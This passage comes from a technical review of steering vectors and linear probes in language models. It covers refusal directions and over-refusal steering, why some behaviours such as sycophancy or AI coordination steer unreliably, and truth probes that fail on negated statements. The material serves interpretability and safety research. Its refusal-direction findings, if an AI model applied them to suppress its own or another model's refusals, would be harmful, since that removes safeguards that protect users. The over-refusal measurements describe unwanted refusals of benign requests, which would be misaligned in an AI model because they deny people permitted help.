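Without matched pairs, a researcher can compute a separate difference of means for each known subtype of the concept, using "absent" texts of the same subtype, and compare the directions. This comparison also needs a baseline, which is the cosine similarity between vectors from two random samples of one subtype. In the earlier example of sampling error, the true difference was 1 unit long, each class had 100 examples, and each of the 1,600 coordinates had a standard deviation of 3. The squared length of the sampling error is then about 1,600 × 2 × 9/100 = 288. Two independent estimates of the same difference would have a cosine similarity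 of about 1/(1 + 288), or 0.003, so a low similarity between two subtypes may be due only to small samples.

### Clusters of harmful instructions

Abdullaev and colleagues, who propose steering with several displacements instead of one, present PCA and t-SNE plots of last-token activations from Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with each point coloured by its k-means cluster. The plots show differently coloured regions, but k-means would also produce such regions by dividing a single round cloud.

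Their more informative evidence comes from applying k-means to Gemma 2 9B's activations on harmful instructions and reading the instructions in each of the ten clusters. They gave the clusters labels such as malware, misinformation and the planning of fraud. The clusters seem to reflect wording as well as topic. All of their listed examples from the fraud cluster begin with "Outline", and all of those from the misinformation cluster begin with "Write". Requests for material that promotes violence appear in two clusters.

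The list shows that similar instructions have nearby activations, but this would also be true if the activations varied smoothly from one kind of instruction to the next, with no gaps. The list also doesn't answer the second question, because the harmless instructions in the study come from a different dataset and are not counterparts of the harmful ones. Abdullaev and colleagues varied k from 1 to 15 and found no clear relation between the number of clusters and the effect of steering, although several values above 1 worked better than 1. This gives little support to the idea that the activations have a natural number of clusters.

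### The lengths of activation differences

Braun uses different data in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* and reaches the opposite conclusion, that complex multimodal distributions are not the reason some behaviours steer unreliably. The paper examines 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, with 500 pairs of prompts for each. The two prompts in a pair have opposite answers to the same question. Braun subtracted one prompt's layer 13 activation from the other's and plotted the lengths of the resulting vectors. For every behaviour, the lengths formed roughly one bell-shaped peak with a slight skew. After Braun rescaled the lengths to an average of 1, the curves for behaviours that steer well looked much like those for behaviours that steer badly.

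These vectors are displacements, so they are relevant to the second question, but the data support a narrower conclusion because length doesn't indicate direction. For example, the displacements (0, 4) and (4, 0) both have a length of 4, so a plot of their lengths would show one sharp peak, even though the displacements form two separate groups and their average, (2, 2), fits neither.

The prompts probably produce such groups. In datasets with answers "A" and "B", the matching answer varies between the two letters, so each displacement contains a behaviour part, $c$, plus or minus a letter part, $\delta$. If the two parts are perpendicular, $c + \delta$ and $c - \delta$ have the same length, and the plot shows one peak for two groups. This split does little harm, since the letter parts cancel in the average when both letters match equally often. However, a split in the behaviour part could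 be just as hard to see in the plot. Braun's data therefore rule out groups of displacements with clearly different lengths, but not groups with different directions. The plots are also smoothed curves that Braun judged by eye, and smoothing can merge two nearby peaks.

### Directions for different kinds of refusal

Refusal is the most closely studied case. Arditi and colleagues (2024) reported that a single direction, computed as a difference of means, largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, asked whether the same direction controls all kinds of refusal. They collected 11 categories of prompts from four datasets. Some prompts ask for harmful content, such as hate speech or help with a crime. Others are incomplete, ask for something the model cannot do, or treat it as a person. For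 each category, they subtracted the average activation for 32 benign prompts from the average for 32 prompts that the model should not simply answer.

In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these vectors was typically 0.4 to 0.6. The lowest was −0.06, between incomplete requests and a set designed to test over-refusal, and the highest was 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes. Sampling error cannot explain these differences. When Joad and colleagues computed several vectors from different samples of the same category, those vectors had an average similarity between 0.96 and 0.99. In the smallest categories, which have 50 prompts, two samples of 32 must share at least 14 prompts, which raises their similarity. But the largest single-source pools, with hundreds or thousands of prompts, gave similar results.

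A vector can be stable even if the activations behind it form several clusters. Joad and colleagues drew 100 small samples from a pool of nearly 20,000 prompts, and the resulting vectors had an average similarity of 0.96 with the vector from the whole pool. They infer that the direction is "tightly concentrated around a single mode". This is true of the averages, but averages of 32 activations gather around one point even if the individual activations form two distant clusters.

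The 11 vectors themselves fall loosely into two groups. One contains the seven vectors related to safety and content policy, and the other contains the four for incomplete, unanswerable, unsupported and personal requests. The average similarity is 0.71 within the first group, 0.64 within the second and 0.42 between them. Joad and colleagues chose two groups because that number had the highest silhouette score of those they compared, but this method could not have produced a single group.

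One shared vector would still capture much of this variation. The average of all 55 pairwise similarities is 0.55. If $r_1, \dots, r_{11}$ are the vectors scaled to length 1, the squared length of their mean is

$$\|\bar r\|^2 = \frac{1}{11} + \frac{10}{11} \times 0.55 \approx 0.59.$$

The mean therefore has length 0.77, which is also the average cosine similarity between the 11 vectors and their mean. Two vectors can be far apart while both are fairly close to a third that lies between them.

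It is less clear that the vectors represent different displacements. Ten of the 11 categories used the same pool of benign prompts, so differences between their vectors come almost entirely from where the refused prompts lie. An incomplete question, for example, differs from an ordinary benign prompt in form as well as in the response it calls for. A cleaner measurement would compare each incomplete question with a completed version of itself.

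Joad and colleagues checked whether topic explains the differences. They had a language model label the subject of each prompt without giving it the prompt's category, then merged the labels into 18 topics. Politics and law appeared in all 11 categories, and the most common topic, violence and weapons, covered only 12% of the prompts. Topic alone therefore does not separate the categories, though the check did not cover wording or length.

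They also rewrote prompts to keep the topic but call for a different kind of refusal, computed new vectors from them, and used these to steer Gemma on 50 harmful prompts. Steering with the vector from safety prompts rewritten as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited inability to 26, from 6 without steering. The vectors from three rewrites toward safety added only four to seven safety refusals, which could be chance, and those from two other rewrites had no measurable effect in the intended direction. The kind of refusal therefore explains part of the difference between the vectors in at least one case.

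### Similar effects from different directions

The vectors had more similar effects than their geometry suggests. Joad and colleagues used each vector to steer each model toward refusal, then measured how often the model refused prompts it should refuse and how often it refused benign ones (over-refusal). The table gives the ranges for Gemma.

| Steering strength | Refusal, 7 safety and policy vectors | Over-refusal, same vectors | Refusal, 4 other vectors | Over-refusal, same vectors |
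|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95–99% | 56–82% | 91–96% | 38–40% |
| 60 | 99–100% | 96–100% | 94–100% | 47–71% |
| 100 | 100% | 98–100% | 98–100% | 88–97% |

At a strength of 100, the model refuses almost everything, so similar results there are little evidence that the vectors themselves are similar. At strengths of 30 and 60, the safety vectors cause much more over-refusal than the other four vectors do at the same strength. But the other four at 60 give roughly the same combinations of refusal and over-refusal as the safety vectors at 30. The two groups seem to follow nearly the same trade-off, with the safety vectors reaching a given point on it at a lower strength.

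This would happen if the decision to refuse depended mainly on one linear score, $s(x) = \beta \cdot x + c$. Steering with strength $\alpha$ along $r$ changes the score by $\alpha\,\beta \cdot r$. A vector with a smaller dot product with $\beta$ needs more strength to produce the same change, and any part of $r$ perpendicular to $\beta$ has no effect on the decision. Under this explanation, two refusal vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.5 could both steer the refusal rate.

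The other two models show exceptions to this pattern. Steering Qwen 7B along the vector for incomplete requests left the refusal and over-refusal rates near 50%, the same as without steering. In Llama 3 8B, steering along the vector for the same category led to 65% refusal and 70% over-refusal, while most other vectors pushed both rates above 90%.

The perpendicular parts do affect how the model refuses. A language model classified the reasons given in 25 steered refusals for each vector. In Gemma, every refusal along the vectors for unsupported and personal requests cited the model's nature or abilities, and every refusal along three of the safety vectors cited harm or ethics. Along the vector for incomplete requests, 76% of refusals treated the prompt as unclear. In Llama, the reasons were more mixed, and safety was the most common reason for nine of the 11 vectors. One averaged refusal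 vector is therefore enough to set how often a model refuses, but it blends the reasons for refusing.

Joad and colleagues looked for a common core with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, whose frequency rose most from benign to refused prompts. Between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, appeared in all 11 lists. The shared benign prompts explain some of this overlap, because a feature that is rare on those prompts has an advantage in nearly every list.

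### Over-refusal within tasks

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, compared refusals of harmful requests with over-refusals, such as declining to translate a sentence because it mentions killing. They recorded the 4,096-dimensional activations of Llama 3.1 8B on 280 prompts in five task formats, including translation and sentiment analysis.

Maskey and colleagues found that the activations clustered mainly by task. With the five tasks as clusters, the silhouette score peaked at 0.45 in layer 12. When they instead compared refused with answered prompts within each task, the highest score was 0.17, in a later layer. These clusters come from known labels, which avoids the circularity of scoring clusters that k-means found. However, they reflect wording, because prompts for one task share an instruction template. A linear probe could already identify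 the task with 80% accuracy in the first layer.

The over-refused prompts lay inside their task clusters, close to the answered prompts for the same task. Refused and answered prompts were farther apart when the tasks were pooled. Maskey and colleagues conclude that pooling exaggerates the separation because it mixes differences between tasks with the difference between refusing and answering. This is the problem described earlier, in which the classes contain the subtypes in different proportions.

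The average over-refusal vector had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the vector for harmful refusals at layer 17, so the harmful-refusal direction accounts for only 17% of the over-refusal vector's squared length. The vectors for harmful refusal in different tasks were more consistent, and a single direction captured 79.7% of that set.

The figure of 0.41 may partly reflect a difference between tasks. All 48 over-refusals in the main dataset come from sentiment analysis and translation, while more than half of the answered prompts come from other tasks. If Maskey and colleagues subtracted the pooled averages, as their formula indicates, the vector partly encodes the prompt's task. The main dataset also has over-refusals for only two tasks, so comparing their directions gives only weak evidence that over-refusal directions vary by task in general. Maskey and colleagues report that refusal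 directions also separate by task in an extended set of 3,725 prompts covering 12 tasks.

Joad and colleagues subtracted the average activation for benign prompts that the model answered from the average for benign prompts that it refused. The resulting over-refusal vector had an average similarity of only 0.10 with the vector for harmful refusals. Sampling error does not explain the low value, because repeated estimates of the over-refusal vector had an average similarity of 0.77 with one another.

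The over-refusal vector changed greatly with the choice of prompts. A second version, computed from a different dataset, had a similarity of only 0.15 with the first but 0.53 with the vector for harmful refusals. This version used only 23 refused prompts, so some of the disagreement is noise. Even so, the displacement for over-refusal seems to vary with the kind of prompt.

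## Why one steering vector works for some behaviours and fails for others

If the displacement for a concept varies from prompt to prompt, as it seems to for over-refusal, one averaged vector should steer some inputs well and others badly. Researchers have measured such failures on thousands of multiple-choice questions and found that the failures depend strongly on the behaviour. Simple statistics of the activations predict which behaviours can be steered well, but they explain much less about why steering fails for the others.

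### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to study how a steering vector's effect varies between individual inputs. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about personality traits, political and religious views, sycophancy, truthfulness and risky AI behaviour. For each dataset, they computed a vector from 40% of the questions by contrastive activation addition and tested it on another 50%, in both Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat.

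Their measure uses logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. If $y^+$ is the answer that matches the behaviour and $y^-$ is the other answer, the model's propensity for the behaviour is

$$m = \text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-).$$

Tan and colleagues measured $m$ at seven multipliers between −1.5 and 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the steerability. For example, if $m$ rises steadily from −1 at a multiplier of −1 to 3 at a multiplier of 1, the steerability is 2. An input is anti-steerable if its slope is negative, which means the vector pushes the model away from the intended answer.

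All the datasets contained some anti-steerable inputs, and in several of them almost half were. The distribution of slopes tended to have one peak in datasets that steered well, and more often had two in datasets that steered badly. Sometimes one of the two peaks was at a negative slope, as in a dataset about preferring small immediate rewards to larger later ones.

### The answer letter

Two peaks in the effects of steering can come from the answer format rather than from two clusters of the concept. Tan and colleagues found that the effect often depended on whether the answer matching the behaviour was labelled A or B, or whether it was "Yes" or "No", which they call steerability bias. This bias explained a large part of the variation between inputs in some datasets and little in others, and the favoured letter differed between datasets.

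Suppose the vector raises $m$ by 0.5 through the behaviour itself, but its bias also raises the logit of A relative to B by 1 on every question. Then $m$ rises by 1.5 when A is the matching answer and falls by 0.5 when B is. The average effect is still positive, but half of the inputs are anti-steerable and the effects form two peaks.

Tan and colleagues balanced the letters in the training data, but the later layers may still respond to the averaged vector more strongly for one letter than for the other.

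For a small push, the change in $m$ on an input with activation $h$ is approximately

$$\Delta m \approx \alpha\, \nabla m(h) \cdot v,$$

where the gradient $\nabla m(h)$ lists how fast $m$ rises along each coordinate. If the gradient were the same for every input, the vector would move every input in the same direction, however widely the activations were spread. Anti-steerable inputs therefore require a response that differs between inputs, whether because of the answer letter or because of the content of the question.

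### New prompts

Tan and colleagues also tested whether a vector computed from one version of a prompt works on another. They added sentences such as "You believe you are being watched by humans" to the user's message, or replaced the system message (the general instructions that precede a conversation) with them. Steering usually worked well with the altered prompts on the same datasets where it worked well with the original ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Steerability was lower on average with the altered prompts, especially in Qwen.

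A vector transferred somewhat better between two versions when the unsteered model was about as likely to show the behaviour in both. This limitation matters because people often want to steer a model toward behaviour it does not normally show.

Datasets that were easier to steer in one model also tended to be easier to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But both models received the same questions in the same layout, so the difficulty of steering some datasets could come from the behaviours themselves or from how the questions present them.

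### Two predictors of success

Braun and colleagues looked for an explanation in the activations used to compute the vector. They used 36 of these datasets and Llama 2 7B Chat, with 250 pairs of prompts for each vector and 500 test questions. They measured success by the change in $m$ at a multiplier of 1, and counted an input as anti-steerable if $m$ fell. About a third of all inputs were anti-steerable, but the share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets.

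Steering had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs on datasets where individual displacements between training activations aligned more closely with the steering vector, or where the training activations had a higher d' along the difference of means. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports that these rank correlations are statistically significant. Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour.

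A steering vector can evidently work well without closely resembling most of the displacements it averages. For the behaviours that steered best, the displacements were typically about twice as long as the vector, which implies an average cosine similarity to it of roughly 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees. For the behaviours that steered worst, the displacements were more than four times as long as the vector, which implies a similarity below about 0.25.

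Braun's thesis also reports separation along directions from trained classifiers, with little or no overlap between the classes even for behaviours that steered badly. This is weak evidence that the model represents those behaviours clearly, because Braun trained the classifiers and measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations. Each activation has 4,096 coordinates, and with more coordinates than activations, the classifiers would have separated even random noise.

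### Different vectors with similar success

Braun and colleagues then varied the training prompts. In the standard format, each prompt ends with one of the two answers. The six other formats add an instruction for or against the behaviour, five worked examples, or both, and some leave out the final answer. For the same behaviour, vectors from different formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Vectors from all seven formats had positive effects on average, and no format was consistently best. Depending on the format, 29% to 43% of inputs were anti-steerable.

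Behaviours that steered well with one format usually steered well with the others. Braun's thesis reports a correlation above 0.8 across datasets for many pairs of formats. As with the refusal vectors discussed earlier, each vector may contain part of the same effective direction.

The results for individual questions fit this explanation less well. The questions that steered well often differed between two formats, and the five-example format's effects were negatively correlated with those of many other formats. If all the vectors worked only through one shared direction, they should have failed on the same questions. The parts they do not share seem to matter too, in ways that vary by question.

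The formats with instructions also weaken the case that high agreement causes reliable steering. When the prompts contained an instruction and no final answer, vectors computed from only 10 pairs had an average similarity above 0.95 for most datasets. This requires the displacements to agree closely, yet steering was no more reliable. A likely reason is that every "present" prompt began with the same encouraging instruction and every "absent" prompt with the same discouraging one, so all the displacements included the difference between the two instructions.

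Braun tested the vectors only on questions in the standard format, which may have biased this comparison in favour of vectors from that format.

### Separation in six models

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended the search for predictors to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They used 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety, and computed a difference of means at each layer. Their measure of success was again the slope of $m$.

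Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\text{tr}\,\Sigma_+ + \text{tr}\,\Sigma_-},$$

where $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ are the covariance matrices of the two classes, and the trace, tr, adds up the variances of all coordinates. In the report's first example, $v$ was (3, 1) and each class had a variance of 1 in both coordinates, so the ratio is 10/4 = 2.5. Unlike d', it counts spread in every direction and not just along $v$.

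The table shows how directional agreement and two geometric measures, manifold capacity and intrinsic dimension, correlate with steerability. Manifold capacity is high if a linear boundary can still separate the classes after a random projection to few dimensions. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent directions the displacements vary in.

| Predictor | Range over the six models | All models, controlling for dataset | All models, controlling for layer |
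|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Controlling for dataset means subtracting each dataset's average from both variables to compare layers within a dataset. Controlling for layer compares datasets at the same layer. The correlations for the two strongest predictors persisted under both controls, although their rank correlations both fell to 0.56 when Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for dataset. They applied the two controls separately, so a cause that affects particular datasets only at particular layers could still produce the correlations. Neighbouring layers also have similar activations, so the dataset–layer pairs provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would.

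### The length of the vector

These correlations may partly reflect the length of the steering vector. A multiplier of 1 adds the whole difference of means, so a vector twice as long has roughly twice the slope, even if its direction is no better. The signal-to-noise ratio contains the squared length of $v$, and d' also rises with length. Directional agreement is related to length too. Braun's thesis found that single displacements had similar lengths in different datasets, but the steering vectors had very different lengths because the displacements cancelled more in some datasets than in others.

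Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the numerator of their ratio, length, by itself on the persona datasets. In the four Qwen and Gemma models, it correlated with steerability at 0.60 to 0.72, compared with 0.58 to 0.81 for the full ratio. In the two Llama models, the correlations were −0.03 and 0.12, compared with 0.70 and 0.65 for the full ratio. Length therefore accounts for much of the relationship in the Qwen and Gemma models but almost none in the Llama models.

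A steering vector's length cannot explain anti-steerable inputs, because lengthening the vector does not change the sign of its effect as long as the push is small. Braun and colleagues found correlations between the two predictors and the share of anti-steerable inputs. These correlations are therefore better evidence that direction matters than any correlation with the slope.

### A simulation with one true direction

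To find out why separation predicts steerability, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations of the form

$$x = a\,v_0 + \sum_i \beta_i v_i.$$

Here $v_0$ is the true direction of the concept, and its strength $a$ is higher on average in the "present" class. The other terms are 20 to 120 unrelated features with random strengths. In 6,000 runs of 400 pairs each, they computed the difference of means and its cosine similarity with $v_0$. This similarity had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the signal-to-noise ratio and 0.90 with directional agreement. The ratio correlated much more weakly with the number of active features (−0.33) and hardly at all with the overlap between feature directions. They infer that separation predicts steerability because it indicates how well the vector recovers the true direction.

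The strong correlation follows almost directly from the design. If the examples are independent, the sampling error of a difference of means from $n$ pairs has an average squared length of $\|v\|^2/(n \times \text{SNR})$, where $v$ and the ratio are the true values. The estimate's cosine similarity with the true difference is then about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 1/(n \times \text{SNR})}}.$$

With 400 pairs, this is 0.89 for a ratio of 0.01 and 0.53 for a ratio of 0.001. The simulation confirms that noise can lower agreement and degrade the vector. It cannot show whether clusters have an effect, because every artificial activation has the same concept direction.

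Sampling noise does not appear to be the main problem in real models, because most vectors change little as researchers add data. Braun found that for most datasets, a vector from 100 pairs already had a similarity above 0.9 with the vector from 500 pairs. The 500 pairs included the 100, which inflates this figure, but pure noise would have given only about 0.45. A similarity of 0.9 implies that a vector from 250 pairs, the number used for steering, has a similarity of about 0.94 with the vector that unlimited data would give. Most of the vectors were therefore accurate averages, but steering still moved about a third of the inputs the wrong way.

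Noise may matter more for the behaviours that steer worst, whose vectors generally needed more data to settle. But more data would hardly change the vectors for the datasets ranked 29th and 32nd out of 36 for steerability. Vectors from small samples of those datasets had average similarities of 0.87 and 0.90, about the same as for the top-ranked dataset.

For the dataset ranked 34th, the average similarity was 0.19, with a standard deviation of 0.65. Cosine similarities between random vectors in $k$ dimensions have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{k}$, so a value this large suggests that the displacements differ mainly along two or three directions. These plausibly correspond to the answer letter and the choice between "Yes" and "No". But a single cloud stretched along a few directions would give the same standard deviation, so this does not show that the displacements form clusters.

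### Clusters, spread and noise

Low directional agreement can arise in at least three situations. Suppose the steering vector is (1, 0) and every displacement is about 2 units long, which gives an agreement of 0.5.

- The displacements may form two groups, at (1, 1.73) and (1, −1.73). A separate vector for each group would then be exact.
- Each displacement may be (1, 0) plus a part 1.73 units long that points in a different one of thousands of directions, and the model may need that part to change its answer. There are no clusters, but the right displacement still depends on the input.
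- The displacements may look exactly the same as in the second situation, but with extra parts that come from features irrelevant to the behaviour. The plain difference of means is then already the right vector.

The average similarity between two randomly chosen displacements is 0.25 in all three situations. With two groups, however, the individual similarities are either 1 or −0.5, while in the other two situations they are all close to 0.25. A histogram of the pairwise similarities would therefore reveal the groups. The second and third situations have identical activations, so the only way to distinguish them is to steer the model and observe its answers.

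Both Braun et al. and Bhattarai and Alhanai correlate steering success with averages, so their results support the general claim that the displacements differ from one another but do not favour any of these explanations. Applying the cluster tests described earlier to the displacements of behaviours that steer badly could narrow the choice.

### Noise and confounds in training pairs

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, attribute weak steering to irrelevant features in the training activations. They used a sparse autoencoder to break each activation into features, kept only those whose average strength differed most between the classes, rebuilt the activation from them and recomputed the difference of means.

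In Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the top 1,000 features raised the success rate for five of six behaviours. The largest gain was for willingness to coordinate with other AIs, from 38% to 46%, while the rate for refusal fell from 34% to 32%. The average gain was 3.7 percentage points, which is fewer than two of the 50 prompts in each test and could be chance. Choosing the best number of features separately for each behaviour raised the average gain to 6 points, but picking the best of four results favours the new method.

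Zhao and colleagues also amplified the discarded features by factors of up to 12, and steering success generally fell. Adding enough noise can therefore make a vector less effective, but this does not establish that the original noise limited it.

The filter also does little to remove confounds, which are unrelated differences that consistently accompany the concept in the training pairs. If the "present" texts are longer or more formal than the "absent" ones, the features for length or formality differ strongly between the classes, so the filter keeps them. More data does not help either, because the confound is part of the true difference of means. Random noise lowers directional agreement, the statistic that is supposed to predict success, but a confound can raise it, as the shared instructions probably did in Braun's experiment.

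### Strength and layer

A badly chosen steering strength, or multiplier, could also make a good direction look unreliable. Tan and colleagues found similar trends with other ranges of multipliers, so this probably doesn't explain the differences between datasets. It may still explain why steering seems to fail on some individual inputs. If an input's propensity rises at a multiplier of 0.5 but falls below its starting point at 1, the input counts as anti-steerable in Braun's measure, even though the smaller multiplier worked.

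Braun's thesis argues that one steering strength should suit most inputs because the lengths of the displacements vary little within a dataset. But those lengths also reflect irrelevant features, so they do not indicate how much steering each answer needs.

Steering may also fail because the model does not control the behaviour at the chosen layer. Tan and colleagues steered every dataset at layer 13 in Llama and layer 21 in Qwen. When they repeated the search for the best layer on the datasets that steered worst, they found the same layer for almost all of them, so another single layer is unlikely to have worked much better. The behaviour could still depend on several layers together, or on activations at earlier tokens that the steering leaves unchanged.

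### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could compare these explanations by steering the same held-out questions in several ways. All the vectors should have the same length, and each should be tested at several strengths. The main outcome should be the share of anti-steerable inputs, since the average slope depends heavily on the size of the added vector. Each change in the table tests one explanation.

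| Change to the experiment | Explanation supported if fewer inputs are anti-steerable |
|---|---|
| Ask each question in both letter orders and average the two effects | Bias toward an answer letter |
| Compute the vector from many more pairs of the same kind | Sampling noise |
| Rewrite the training pairs so that they differ only in the behaviour | Confounds |
| Use a vector from the question's own subtype | Clusters with different displacements |
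| Use the question's own displacement | Displacements that vary within subtypes |
| Steer at other layers, or at several layers and tokens together | Control of the behaviour elsewhere in the model |

Two of these tests need extra controls. A vector from one subtype should be compared with a vector from an equally large random sample of all subtypes, so that sample size does not affect the result. A question's own displacement includes the difference between the tokens "A" and "B", so adding it could just steer the model towards one letter. Averaging the displacement over both letter orders would remove most of that difference and keep the part related to the behaviour.

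## Truth and deception probes trained on mixed kinds of examples

Differences between the displacements of a concept's subtypes can make a probe inaccurate, as well as a steering vector. If one subtype's displacement points partly against the average, a difference-of-means probe scores that subtype's examples with the concept below its examples without it. The best-documented cases come from research on truth and deception.

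### Affirmative and negated statements

A truth probe predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that probes trained on affirmative statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", failed on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explained this failure in *Truth Is Universal* with two directions. The displacement from the activations of false statements to those of true ones is a general truth direction $g$ plus a polarity direction $p$ for affirmative statements, and $g$ minus $p$ for negated ones.

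Suppose $g$ = (1, 0) and $p$ = (0, 2). The displacement is then (1, 2) for affirmative statements and (1, −2) for negated ones. A probe computed from affirmative statements alone points along (1, 2). For negated statements, moving from false to true changes the probe's score by 1×1 + 2×(−2) = −3, so true statements score lower than false ones.

Adding a few negated statements to the training data does not fix this. If 90% of the true statements and 90% of the false ones are affirmative, the difference of means is 0.9 (1, 2) + 0.1 (1, −2) = (1, 1.6), and a true negated statement still scores 2.2 lower than a false one. With equal numbers of each kind, the polarity parts cancel and the difference of means is (1, 0), the general direction. In this example, the probe scores true statements above false ones for both kinds only if the affirmative share is between 37.5% and 62.5%.

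In the table, each of the four groups (true affirmative, false affirmative, true negated and false negated) also has some spread, as a round Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5. The affirmative and negated statements have the same overall mean.

| Training statements | Difference of means | AUROC on affirmative statements | AUROC on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| All affirmative | (1, 2) | 0.999 | 0.03 |
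| 90% affirmative | (1, 1.6) | 0.999 | 0.05 |
| Half affirmative | (1, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 |

A test set with the same 90/10 mix of statements can hide the problem. On such a set, the probe along (1, 1.6) has an AUROC of 0.95 and the general direction has 0.92, so a researcher who looked only at these scores would choose the probe that fails on negated statements.

When $g$ and $p$ are perpendicular, the dot product of the two displacements is $\|g\|^2 - \|p\|^2$. A probe trained on affirmative statements therefore works on negated ones only if the general part $g$ is longer than the polarity part $p$. Without a general part, the displacements in a balanced mix would cancel completely, as in the earlier four-point example.

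*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) had already reported that truth probes generalized better when the training data contained both statements and their opposites. Marks and Tegmark attributed this to features other than truth having less influence on the probes. In Llama 2 13B and 70B, probes trained on number comparisons with both "larger than" and "smaller than" classified Spanish–English translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. In the larger models, difference-of-means probes generalized about as well as trained classifiers.

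### What the polarity direction represents

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, replicated the two-direction result in Llama 2 7B and found a third direction. For each city, they wrote four statements that named the right or wrong country, with and without "not". They searched for directions along which the four versions for a city differ much more than the statements vary in general.

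On held-out cities, the strongest direction separated true statements from false ones. The second separated statements by whether they would be true without the word "not", and the third separated affirmative statements from negated ones. The method always returns perpendicular directions, so the fact that these three are perpendicular is not a finding.

Bürger's polarity direction matches the second of these, since true affirmative statements and false negated ones both lie on its positive side. A probe that relies on it detects whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not", so it would classify every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. A direction that encoded only the presence of "not" could not separate true affirmative statements from false ones.

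The same method revealed a confound in a dataset of commonsense questions about causes and effects. The strongest direction separated pleasant answers from unpleasant ones, because the two answers to a question often differed in sentiment as well as correctness. The second direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy.

### Differences between layers and models

The balance between the two parts changes across a model's layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a logistic regression probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. From layer 4 onward, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities separated true from false almost perfectly on other affirmative statements, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0.

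Poulis and colleagues also measured the share of truth-related variance along each direction. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more, and the polarity direction's share was shrinking. This pattern would arise if the model first recalled whether the city and the country belong together and only later took the "not" into account. The two-dimensional picture therefore describes one stage of processing, and a difference of means from a middle or late layer is less likely to fail on negation than one from an earlier layer.

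In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared eight Llama models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, including animals, inventors and chemical symbols, and tested them on the negated versions. The probes did better than chance on no topics in Llama 2 7B, four in both Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five in Llama 3.1 70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. From Llama 2 13B Chat upward, difference-of-means probes, linear classifiers and small neural networks performed similarly. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

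The trend may partly reflect the choice of layers. Bao and colleagues tested one layer per model. For the two 8B models, these were layers 12 and 13, near the point where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. When $g$ and $p$ have equal lengths, the dot product above is zero, so a probe built from affirmative statements should perform at about chance on negated ones. It would then score just above 0.5 on some topics and just below 0.5 on others.

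Llama 2 7B may still have a general truth direction, even though the probe that failed to transfer missed it. Schouten and Bloem found one at layer 16 using all four versions of each statement, while Bao and colleagues used only affirmative statements and earlier layers.

### Other kinds of statements

Negation is unusually simple because the two displacements share one part and differ by the sign of another. Other differences between tasks are harder to balance. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A linear probe can evidently read the truth of these statements, since one trained on them had an AUROC of 0.82 on new ones. A probe trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57 on the five-city statements. With two cities, the model can check each one and does not need to count. Performance dropped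 as soon as the list had three cities.

Truth also accounts for less of the variation in the counting task. At layer 25, the probe direction explained 17% of the variance in activations on simple city statements, but only 1% on statements about five cities. The counting class is therefore diffuse in the sense used here, which alone would weaken a probe. The statements also get longer as the task gets harder, so Poulis and colleagues cannot rule out an effect of length.

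The surrounding prompt also affects a probe's direction. On the simple factual tasks, probes trained on statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:" were almost perpendicular to probes trained on the bare statements. Probes trained with differently worded instructions were closely aligned with one another. Replacing the question with an irrelevant sentence also shifted the direction, but by less. A vector computed from bare statements may therefore fit poorly when a user asks the model to check a claim.

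Two further studies give reason to doubt that one line can represent truth. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct at the end of its answers. The probes generally failed on new tasks, although some pairs of tasks transferred better. When they limited each probe to a few coordinates, the probes for those pairs also had more coordinates in common.

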